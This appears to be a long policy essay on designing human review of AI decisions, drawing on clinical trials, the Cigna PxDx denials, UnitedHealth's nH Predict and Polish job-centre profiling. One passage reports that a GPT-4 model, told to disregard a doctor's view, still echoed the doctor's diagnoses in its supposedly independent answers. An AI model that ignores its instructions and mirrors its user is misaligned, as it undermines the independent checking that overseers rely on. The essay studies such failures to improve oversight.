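Blame can also push judges towards harshness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, will have little effect if their managers punish only one kind of error.

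### Four ways to divide the work

Besides adding a human reviewer, an organisation can leave the AI out, let the AI decide alone, or send different cases to different decision-makers.

| Arrangement | Where it makes most sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides alone | The person is more accurate, or the important facts are not in the data | Inconsistent decisions, and errors that the AI would have caught |
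| The AI decides alone | The AI is reliably more accurate, errors are easy to reverse and the law allows it | Nobody notices a shared error |
| The AI advises and a person decides | The person knows things that the AI does not, and overrides well | The person spoils more correct outputs than they fix |
| Routing: some cases go to the AI, others to a person | The AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy | Confident errors escape review |

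The case for letting the AI decide alone has become stronger as models have improved. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, argued that when AI is consistently better than people, it also outperforms people and AI working together. The meta-analyses support this for the tasks they cover. But being consistently better is a demanding condition, because a model that is better on average can still be much worse for patients with a rare disease or applicants who speak a language with little training data. Several of the comparisons the essay cites also took place in simulated examinations. The law may also prohibit letting the AI decide alone, as it does for medical-necessity denials in California.

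Routing cases by the system's confidence can produce fewer errors than handling every case the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with 50 errors, suppose the system has high confidence in 800 claims, with 8 errors among them, and low confidence in the other 200, with 42 errors. If the same caseworker reviews only the 200 low-confidence claims, with the same catch rate and false override rate, they fix about 25 errors and add about 6. Total errors fall to 31, compared with 50 without review and 58 when the caseworker reviews everything. Reviewing the other 800 claims would fix about 5 errors and add about 32.

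The caseworker would also have five times as long for each claim. But claims on which the system has low confidence may be difficult for people too, so the catch rate could fall. The 8 confident errors now reach claimants unless somebody checks a sample of the confident cases. A caseworker who knows that only doubtful claims arrive may also start to see problems that aren't there. Agarwal and colleagues mention a similar worry, that routing may change what radiologists expect of the cases they receive.

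In the study's data, routing cases was clearly better than having radiologists read every X-ray. For one common finding, the best policy reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved about $4.90 of the roughly $10 that a radiologist's time cost per patient. When a missed diagnosis was very harmful, radiologists took part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Few cases called for a radiologist to decide with the AI's help. Better training or a better screen might make such cases more common, since a radiologist who correctly combined their own judgment with the AI's estimate would have outperformed either alone.

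An organization can decide which cases a person reviews by the outcome the software proposes, as well as by the software's confidence. A benefits agency could let software approve claims but send every possible refusal to a caseworker. The software's unreviewed errors would then be wrongful payments, and the caseworker would spend time on the cases where an error can leave someone without income. The caseworker would still need to consider each refusal carefully, because someone who sees only likely refusals could easily get used to refusing.

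Another way to divide the work is to give the person and the AI separate parts of the same case. Software might check dates and calculate an entitlement while a caseworker judges whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tried a fixed division like this. In the newer collection, experiments that divided the work had better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

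### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Accuracy is not the only purpose of a decision. Even where review adds errors, there are three common arguments for keeping a person involved.

One argument for human review is that someone should be responsible for the decision. A claimant who loses her income should be able to find out who made it and ask that person to justify the refusal. Unlike software, an official can give reasons, face questions from a court and lose their job for acting carelessly. The company that supplies the software may have no relationship with the claimant.

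A person can also learn facts that are not in the file. The best judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues seemed to do this, and the radiologists read X-rays better with a clinical history. A caseworker who phones a claimant may learn that she missed an appointment because she was in hospital. This argument is partly about accuracy, but the benefit may not show up in past data if nobody recorded the missing facts.

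Finally, someone subject to a serious decision has a claim to be heard. She may want to explain her situation to a person who can understand it and change their mind. If she is refused without that chance, she may reasonably feel wronged even if the refusal was correct. People in courts and hospitals value being heard apart from any effect it has on the outcome.

One objection is that some people are harmed so that everyone can have these benefits. If human review raises errors from 50 to 58 per 1,000 decisions, eight more people receive the wrong decision, and they might have preferred the software. The objection is strongest when the errors are severe and the claimant never meets the reviewer. It is weaker when a person can provide the same benefits in another way, such as through a quick and easy appeal.

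A more serious objection is that a nominal reviewer secures none of the three. A caseworker who approves two hundred suspensions in a morning cannot explain any of them, learns nothing outside the file and does not hear from the people affected. It may also become harder to tell who is responsible, because the caseworker can blame the software and the agency can blame the caseworker. Albright's finding suggests that decision-makers decide differently when they can shift blame in this way.

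It is not enough either for the reviewer to be qualified and have authority over the decision. Imai and colleagues report that judges in the Utah trial made the first decision about release from the paperwork alone. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal record they looked up and sometimes the score, which they had full authority to reject. There was no hearing at that stage, so they did not hear from the defendant, the defence lawyer or the prosecutor.

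An agency that keeps a human reviewer for these reasons should assign work that serves those reasons. Asking a caseworker to re-estimate a fraud risk that the software already estimates better is a poor use of their time. The caseworker could instead call the claimant before a refusal, ask about anything the file does not explain, and write reasons they are prepared to defend on appeal.

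## Designing what reviewers see, in what order and for how long

A caseworker can question a claimant and write defensible reasons only if the screen and workload allow it. The design choices include when the AI's output appears, what is shown with it, whether the original documents are easy to open, and how many cases the caseworker handles each day. Researchers have tested several of these choices in randomised trials, mostly with doctors, and some results contradict common advice.

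### Who goes first

Reviewers are often told to form their own view before seeing the AI's. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this advice with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and gave an answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their own. Everyone learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then lowered its accuracy in steps, so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

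The participants' accuracy also fell, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time, while those who judged first were right only 52% of the time. There were two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one, so those who judged first agreed with a wrong answer almost half the time, moments after working out their own.

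The participants' first answers did not get significantly worse as the AI failed, so they could still tell the sounds apart. But they lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned the declining reliability unprompted, and 18 did when asked whether the system had changed.

A drop to zero accuracy is artificial. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, which may itself have confused people. With 24 people in each group, the gap in that block is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the trial is better evidence that it doesn't reliably protect against a failing system.

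Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders using an AI that worked well. Seventy US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, gave those answers to the AI and then revised them. The first group scored 85%. The second scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The three-point gap in final scores could easily be chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. However, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, a statistically significant difference.

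The AI alone averaged 87% on these cases, so staying close to its answers mostly helps. But an average can hide the cases that oversight is meant to catch. When the second group revised its answers, its scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to judge photographs of skin conditions, and looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. Whether participants saw the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own made no difference to final accuracy in either group. But seeing it first tended to increase the share of participants who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who also read an explanation from a language model, that share rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues conclude that clinicians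 should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

The 19-point difference is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. Each physician saw only two or three wrong AI answers. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so many would have missed those cases anyway, but the measure still counts them as deferring to the AI. Bad advice can also still mislead people who have already formed an opinion. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers judged each image before they saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points, and students' by 9.6.

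An agency should therefore not expect better decisions just because its reviewers judge first. A stronger reason to ask for a first opinion is that it records what the official thought independently, which matters wherever a legal requirement depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved. These records can also reveal a failing system that no reviewer has noticed. Suppose a reviewer is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and the AI in 90%. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 26% of cases. If the AI starts getting everything wrong, disagreement will rise to 80%, and a manager who reads the monthly totals will see it. Comparing the AI's answers with final decisions gives a weaker signal, because by then reviewers have moved towards the AI.

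The order can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the AI received the doctor's answers first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. They had instructed the model to disregard the doctor's view. Software that offers a second opinion should therefore finish and lock its answer before it receives the reviewer's.

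### Warnings, accuracy figures and traffic lights

A warning about a particular case can help a reviewer decide where to look, unlike a banner stating that AI can make mistakes, which is the same on every case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had training in AI, which had not fully protected doctors from bad advice in the team's earlier trial.

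One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be large or very small.

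The trial presented the two cues together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The heart-sound trial gives some reason to doubt that the general accuracy figure helps. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% led participants to question their own hearing before they questioned the AI. That figure came from a validation test and was badly out of date by the second block. An agency that displays an accuracy figure should take it from recent cases of the same kind and show the date.

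Whether the traffic light helps depends on how many errors the checking models find, because a reviewer may check claims marked green less carefully. The earlier system makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of them without the light, but with it catches 90% of the errors marked red and only 20% of those marked green. If the checkers mark 40 errors red, she catches 38 in all. If they mark only 20 red, she catches 24, fewer than without the light.

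Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones. Models that learned from similar text can miss the same errors, so all three might approve the same mistranslated Pashto sentence. Before adding a light, an agency should test how well its checkers catch errors its own system has made.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

Explaining why the AI reached an answer should help a reviewer spot a bad reason. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning towards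 one diagnosis.

| Form of the advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

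Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, but the last column shows that radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with detailed reasoning as when it came with almost none. Part of the gain arose because the model was right more often when it reasoned in steps. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, though, and the reasoning still did better in another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness. The trial gives good evidence that reasoning helps experts use the AI, but much weaker evidence that it helps them catch its errors.

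The list of five did worst on errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. A fraud tool that lists "undeclared job, undeclared partner or undeclared savings" could likewise keep a caseworker from considering that the bank posted a payment twice.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles with help from an AI that was right on ten of every twelve images. When the AI was right, a language model's explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for an answer and a confidence score alone. When the AI was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. The explanation persuaded people to follow the AI more in both situations. This raised overall accuracy because the AI was usually right, but on these figures the explanation would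 lead to lower accuracy than the answer and score alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

Wrong AI answers barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. This may reflect expertise, as Xu and colleagues argue, but the physicians' accuracy started at only 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. Language-model explanations also brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. This finding is more useful because reviewers who know when they are unsure can ask a colleague.

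In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the Columbia University biomedical informatics department's account of the study, lead author Orson Xu explains that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. Dermatologists do seem to benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised 76 dermatologists' average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them got worse, 34 improved and 22 did not change.

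Caseworkers are experts on benefit rules but usually not on statistical models, so an explanation is more useful to them if it points to evidence they can check. "The claimant declared €400 for March, but this bank statement shows €1,150" directs a caseworker to a specific document, while "Income pattern inconsistent with declared circumstances" sounds more professional but gives her nothing to check. Even the first explanation may not describe what drove the score, so she should treat it as a lead to follow up, not as an account of how the model works.

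Confidence scores help if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 outputs marked 90% turn out to be right. If only 60 do, the scores can lead reviewers to trust the outputs too much. Many risk scores are not probabilities. A score of 87 may mean that a claim ranks above 87% of other claims. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. About 1,300 claims will score 87 or higher, so even if all 200 fraudulent claims are among them, only about 15% of that group will be fraudulent. A caseworker who reads 87 as "87% likely to be fraud" will greatly overestimate the risk. It would be better to tell her what share of similar flags turned out to be right when staff investigated them.

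### Why the reviewer needs the original file

A reviewer who reads only the AI's account of a case can notice contradictions in it, but cannot see what it got wrong or left out. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI described one patient as having a fever, and a doctor objected that the case notes did not mention one. The patient had felt feverish, but the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The AI conceded the mistake, which the doctor could catch only because the notes were available.

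Several outputs may agree because they all repeat the same mistake. If software misreads a payslip for €480 as €4,800, the summary will mention high earnings, the fraud score will rise and the explanation will cite undeclared income. A caseworker who sees all three may think the evidence is overwhelming, much like the radiologists who counted the same faint shadow twice. Checking the payslip itself would reveal the error in seconds.

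Agreement between a reviewer and an AI is informative only if each reached an answer separately. Suppose the AI is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and the reviewer, working from the original file, is right in 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the answer is right in 98.7% of the cases where they agree. If the reviewer instead works from the AI's summary and adopts its conclusion, they also agree, but the answer is right only 95% of the time. Real errors are never wholly unrelated, because a confusing file can mislead both the reviewer and the AI, so the actual accuracy when they agree lies somewhere between 95% and 98.7%.

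The reviewer should also see what the AI received. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators took ultrasound scans of the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few for a precise estimate, but poor input can also cause errors in any office that scans paper. If the second page of a letter is missing or illegible, the software may treat the letter as complete. The screen should therefore list every document that the software could not read.

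Reviewers need access to the original, but having access doesn't ensure that they rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones, even though they could see the images the whole time. A workflow should therefore ask reviewers for something they can get only from the file, such as which document most influenced their first opinion.

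When evidence has been translated from a language the official doesn't know, the equivalent safeguard is a quick way to have an interpreter check the decisive sentences against the recording or source text.

### How many reviewers the work needs

An agency can work out how much time reviews will take before it buys the software. Suppose it has 400 cases a day and a proper review takes 12 minutes, which adds up to 80 hours of work a day. A reviewer with six working hours a day, after breaks, meetings and email, can do 30 cases, so the agency needs 14 reviewers. If each is away one working day in six, it must employ at least 16 to keep up on average.

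| Reviewers at work | Minutes per case if they review all 400 | Cases they can review at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12.6 | 400, with a little to spare |
| 8 | 7.2 | 240 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 120 |

The assumed 12 minutes is realistic for a written case. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI and followed the instructions took 723 seconds per case, or about 12 minutes. Those who saw the AI first took 631 seconds. When the researchers included everyone, the gap fell to 57 seconds and was not statistically significant. If caseworkers resemble doctors in this respect, asking for a first opinion would add about 57 to 92 seconds per case. At 400 cases a day, that comes to between six and ten hours, or one to two more reviewers.

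An agency with four reviewers and 400 flagged cases has three options, which the phrase "human review of every case" obscures. It can spend 3.6 minutes on each case, which may not be long enough to open the bank statements. It can review 120 cases properly and continue payments in the other 280 despite the flags. Or it can hire ten more people. The second option is usually better than the first when a flag can cost someone their income, particularly if the agency reviews the 120 flags most likely to be right. The agency will miss some overpayments, and it should include that loss in the business case for the software.

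The trials discussed here didn't vary how much time reviewers had, so they don't show how fast the catch rate falls when reviewers have less time. An agency has to measure that on its own cases. A timer that blocks quick decisions is a poor substitute for that measurement. Spitzer and colleagues made radiologists spend at least ten seconds on each case, which prevents careless clicking but doesn't ensure that reviewers read the case.

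Workload also affects how reviewers feel about the job and how they approach it. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was prone to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops recorded participants' experiences, not how many errors they caught. Concentrating on borderline grades may be sensible in an exam, but a benefits agency that checks only borderline scores will miss errors in cases the AI scored far from the cutoff.

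### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial

Human review can be very brief. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. This simple program compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

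At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. At 12 minutes each, they would have spent 60,000 hours. A company scorecard credited one doctor with 121,000 denials in two months, which is less than ten seconds per claim even if she did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records, and one former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 claims in ten seconds.

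Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied to ProPublica that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a fuller reply published later, Cigna (2023) stated that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial. The company added that PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid the vast majority of the claims it reviewed, and that denials through the system made up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.

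These points reduce the stakes of each denial but do not address the report that doctors spent only seconds on each one. They also support a reasonable argument that a doctor adds little when a rule is simple and the sums are small. An insurer that believes this could call the decision automated, where the law allows that, and make appeals easy. Cigna's denial letters instead carried a doctor's signature. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a letter stating that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The company had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would have revealed few such errors.

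The courts have not settled whether the review was adequate. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over the system to proceed in March 2025. The judge also dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the named patients, but gave the patients a chance to amend those claims. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their joint stipulation in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026).

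### A screen for a benefits fraud flag

In this example, an agency's software flags claims that may be fraudulent, and a reviewer decides whether to suspend payment. The workflow below fits the 12-minute budget. Its timings are assumptions to test in a pilot.

| Step | What the screen shows | What the reviewer records | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the claim | The application, bank and wage records, letters and earlier decisions, with no flag or score | "No concern", "concern" or "cannot tell", and the document that mattered most | 5 |
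| 2. Check the flag | Whether the software flagged the claim; each discrepancy it found, with a link to the page; documents it could not read; how often similar flags proved right, with the date | For each discrepancy: correct, mistaken, or explained by something in the file | 3 |
| 3. Ask the claimant, if suspension is still possible | Contact details and the points that remain open | The claimant's answers, or the attempts to reach them | 2 on average: a ten-minute call in one case out of five |
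| 4. Decide | The reviewer's first opinion beside the software's result, with equally prominent buttons to continue payment, suspend it or refer the case to a colleague | The decision, the reasons in the reviewer's own words, and what changed their mind if they departed from their first opinion | 2 |

For example, a claimant declared €400 a month but received €1,150 in September. In the first step, the reviewer finds a letter from a farm about three weeks of harvest work and records "no concern". In the second step, she learns that the software flagged the September payment. She confirms that the amount is correct, marks it as explained by the letter, and continues his benefit without calling him. If he had sent no letter, a phone call could have produced the same explanation before he lost any money.

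Hiding the flag in the first step achieves little if every claim in the queue has one, because the reviewer already knows that the claim was flagged. The agency should mix in some unflagged claims. If one claim in five is unflagged, 80 of the 400 daily reviews go to unflagged claims, which leaves only 320 for flagged ones. The reviewer can still guess that most claims have a flag, but she can no longer be sure about the one in front of her. The unflagged claims may also reveal fraud that the software missed.

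The screen leaves out the overall risk score because a number such as 87, shown without explanation, sways reviewers more than it informs them. It also leaves out a traffic-light rating until the agency has tested one on its own errors. Reviewers cannot approve cases in batches. They must write their own reasons, without a draft from the software, whether they agree with the flag or not. If only overrides required an explanation, reviewers could save time by agreeing.

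For each case, the system stores the first opinion, the software's result and the final decision, as the thyroid review recommends for clinicians. It also stores the software version, the documents the reviewer opened and the time spent on each step. With these records, the agency can count how often reviewers changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the software's result, and how often they did the reverse. The agency should interpret the times cautiously, because a bank statement can stay open on the screen when the reviewer isn't reading it.

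Payment continues until the reviewer has completed all the steps that apply. If nobody reviews a flag within ten working days, the flag expires, and the agency treats the expiry as a sign that it has too few reviewers or too many flags.

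## Choosing, training and protecting reviewers

The fraud-flag workflow relies on a reviewer who can reject a flag without getting into trouble, knows enough to recognise a bad one, stays attentive through thirty cases a day and wants to get each case right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four matching conditions for effective oversight, based on what a person would need to reduce risk. Some available action must prevent the harm, and the reviewer must know about both the harm and the action, be able to carry out the action, and want to do so. For each condition, the table adds a check that an organisation could run.

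| Condition | Meaning | A check | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can change the outcome | Follow ten recent overrides through to the payment or letter | Someone further along routinely restores the AI's result |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer knows enough about the case, the system and the options | Ask what the software could not see in a real case | Reviewers cannot name a type of case that it handles badly |
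| Self-control | The reviewer can choose an action, stay attentive and follow through | Compare decisions on similar cases early and late in a shift | Overrides dwindle as the day goes on |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to prevent harm and has no conflicting interest | Read the reviewer's targets, bonus rules and reporting line | The manager with a savings target also rates the reviewers |

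A person can have causal power formally but not in practice. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option" and give the example of a workplace that ignores the human's actions by default. All four conditions are matters of degree, and they deliberately don't specify how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control.

According to Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly organises the AI Act's oversight article around the reviewer's authority, comprehension and working environment. The Act's duties to assign competent staff and give them authority overlap with much of the four conditions. But Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, since the law regulates conduct, not motives. An agency could therefore train its reviewers and give them an override button,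 but still reward them for never using it.

### Poland's job-centre clerks

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. The software gave each answer on a 24-question form up to 8 points, and a higher total meant a person seemed harder to employ. Anyone with more than 59 points went into the third profile, which excluded them from the regular training and job schemes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. The third profile's one advantage was free health insurance without any duty to look for work.

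Clerks at Polish job centres could change the profile that software assigned to a person, but they seldom did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that they changed just under 1 in 100 profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts corrections at below 4%, so the early figure should not be used for the whole period. Even 4% is low for a tool that 44% of job centres described as useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider profiles in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Clerks also had to justify a profile only if it differed from the software's.

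The clerks also had little basis for judging whether a profile was right. The ministry had adjusted the scoring formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur argue that the profiles therefore reflected decisions about how to distribute money more than people's chances of finding work.

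However, some clerks influenced the result through the data they entered, so the low correction rate does not prove that they always deferred to the software. A clerk who thought that a man belonged in the second profile could choose answers for him that carried fewer points, and the records would then show the clerk agreeing with the computer. These hidden overrides may have helped some people, but the clerks recorded no reasons that anyone could check, and an agency that counts only formal overrides will miss them.

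*How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, traces the clerks' oversight to the influence of policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A course on automation bias would have addressed few of these. The government abolished the profiles in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal held that the rules on the data they used belonged in an act of parliament.

### The allegations about nH Predict

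A numerical target can discourage overrides even if supervisors never object to them. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth mentioned earlier concerns nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care older patients will need after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used it to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The health news site STAT had reported that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

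If that goal applied to each patient, an employee could depart from a 20-day projection by less than five hours. If it applied to the average across patients, she could give one patient three extra days only by taking three days from others. Either way, she would have almost no room to depart from the projections, even if she had full authority to disagree with them.

UnitedHealth rejects this account. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, said that nobody uses the tool to make coverage determinations. The spokesperson said that the tool serves "as a guide" to the help a patient may need, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. The company's description of the tool and STAT's report of a target could both be accurate,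 because staff who must stay close to the tool's projections have reason to treat them as more than guidance.

UnitedHealth's internal records may settle the point. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case* (Albarazi, 2026) reports that these include records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert declarations on class certification to 14 September. At that point the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients or made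 any finding on whether their allegations are true.

### Making it safe to disagree

Suppose software flags benefit claimants whose payments it recommends suspending, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each flag. If she accepts a wrong flag, she can blame the software, but if she rejects a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. If she expects five times as much blame for wrongly rejecting a flag as for wrongly accepting one, she minimizes her expected blame by accepting each flag unless she is more than 83% sure it is wrong. When she is 70% sure, rejecting the flag carries an expected blame of 1.5 units (30% of five), while accepting it carries 0.7 (70% of one). To protect herself, she would therefore suspend payments to a claimant she thinks is probably entitled to them.

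Quotas add to the pressure. Suppose a reviewer is expected to complete 30 cases a day at 12 minutes each. If every override requires 10 more minutes of paperwork, six overrides add an hour to her day's work, and if she can't work late, she finishes five cases short of her target.

Agencies should still require justifications. Sterz and colleagues expect that having to explain decisions may make people pay closer attention, but warn that people may also avoid an override if they cannot think of a good explanation for the report. An agency can keep the benefit by requiring reasons for every decision, as the fraud-flag workflow does. Supervisors should check samples of both agreements and overrides, and judge them by the evidence available at the time. The daily target should allow for the time that overrides take. A quota of overrides would be no better than a quota of agreements, because reviewers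 would meet it by changing some correct outputs.

Reviewers also need some independence from people who benefit when they agree with the AI. In one of the team's examples, an HR manager must find the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to interview people who look weaker on paper. In a benefits agency, the manager responsible for recovering overpayments should not write the reviewers' appraisals. Reviewers who suspect that the whole system is failing should be able to report the problem to someone other than the person who bought the system.

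This protection must have limits, because reviewers can override outputs for bad reasons. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and marks down applicants of colour whom the software ranked highly. People in badly designed jobs may also override outputs just to feel needed. An agency should therefore look for patterns in each reviewer's overrides, including whether they disadvantage particular groups of claimants. Better jobs may also help, as Faas and colleagues suggest that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, although it will not reform someone who means harm.

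### Whom to choose and what to teach them

The choice of reviewer can matter a great deal. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, only one judge in ten improved on the algorithm by overriding it. Seniority may not identify good reviewers, so an agency can instead test candidates on closed cases with known answers, first without the AI's output and then with it. It can then choose people who do well without help and change their minds for good reasons. Reviewers also need to know the subject. Someone who understands neural networks but has never met a seasonal worker may not realise why a letter from a farm explains a sudden payment.

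Professional experience may not be enough to prepare someone to review AI advice. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter points out that judges have extensive training in their own work, but that there is little research on how to improve their judgement of AI advice. The trial of AI-trained doctors who received flawed GPT-4o advice suggests that general AI literacy doesn't fill that gap. Like a standing warning that AI can make mistakes, it doesn't help a reviewer decide which files to doubt.

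For that, she needs to know about the particular system:

- which documents and data it receives, and which it cannot read;
- where it errs most often, in which direction, and how recent the figures are;
- what a score or flag measures, and what share of similar flags proved right;
- what changed in the last update;
- how to reject an output, and what happens to the case afterwards.

The AI Act's list of what reviewers must be able to do includes interpreting the output, but Sterz and colleagues note that it does not mention the input. Understanding the input helps reviewers decide what to check. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software often misreads scanned payslips will check those first.

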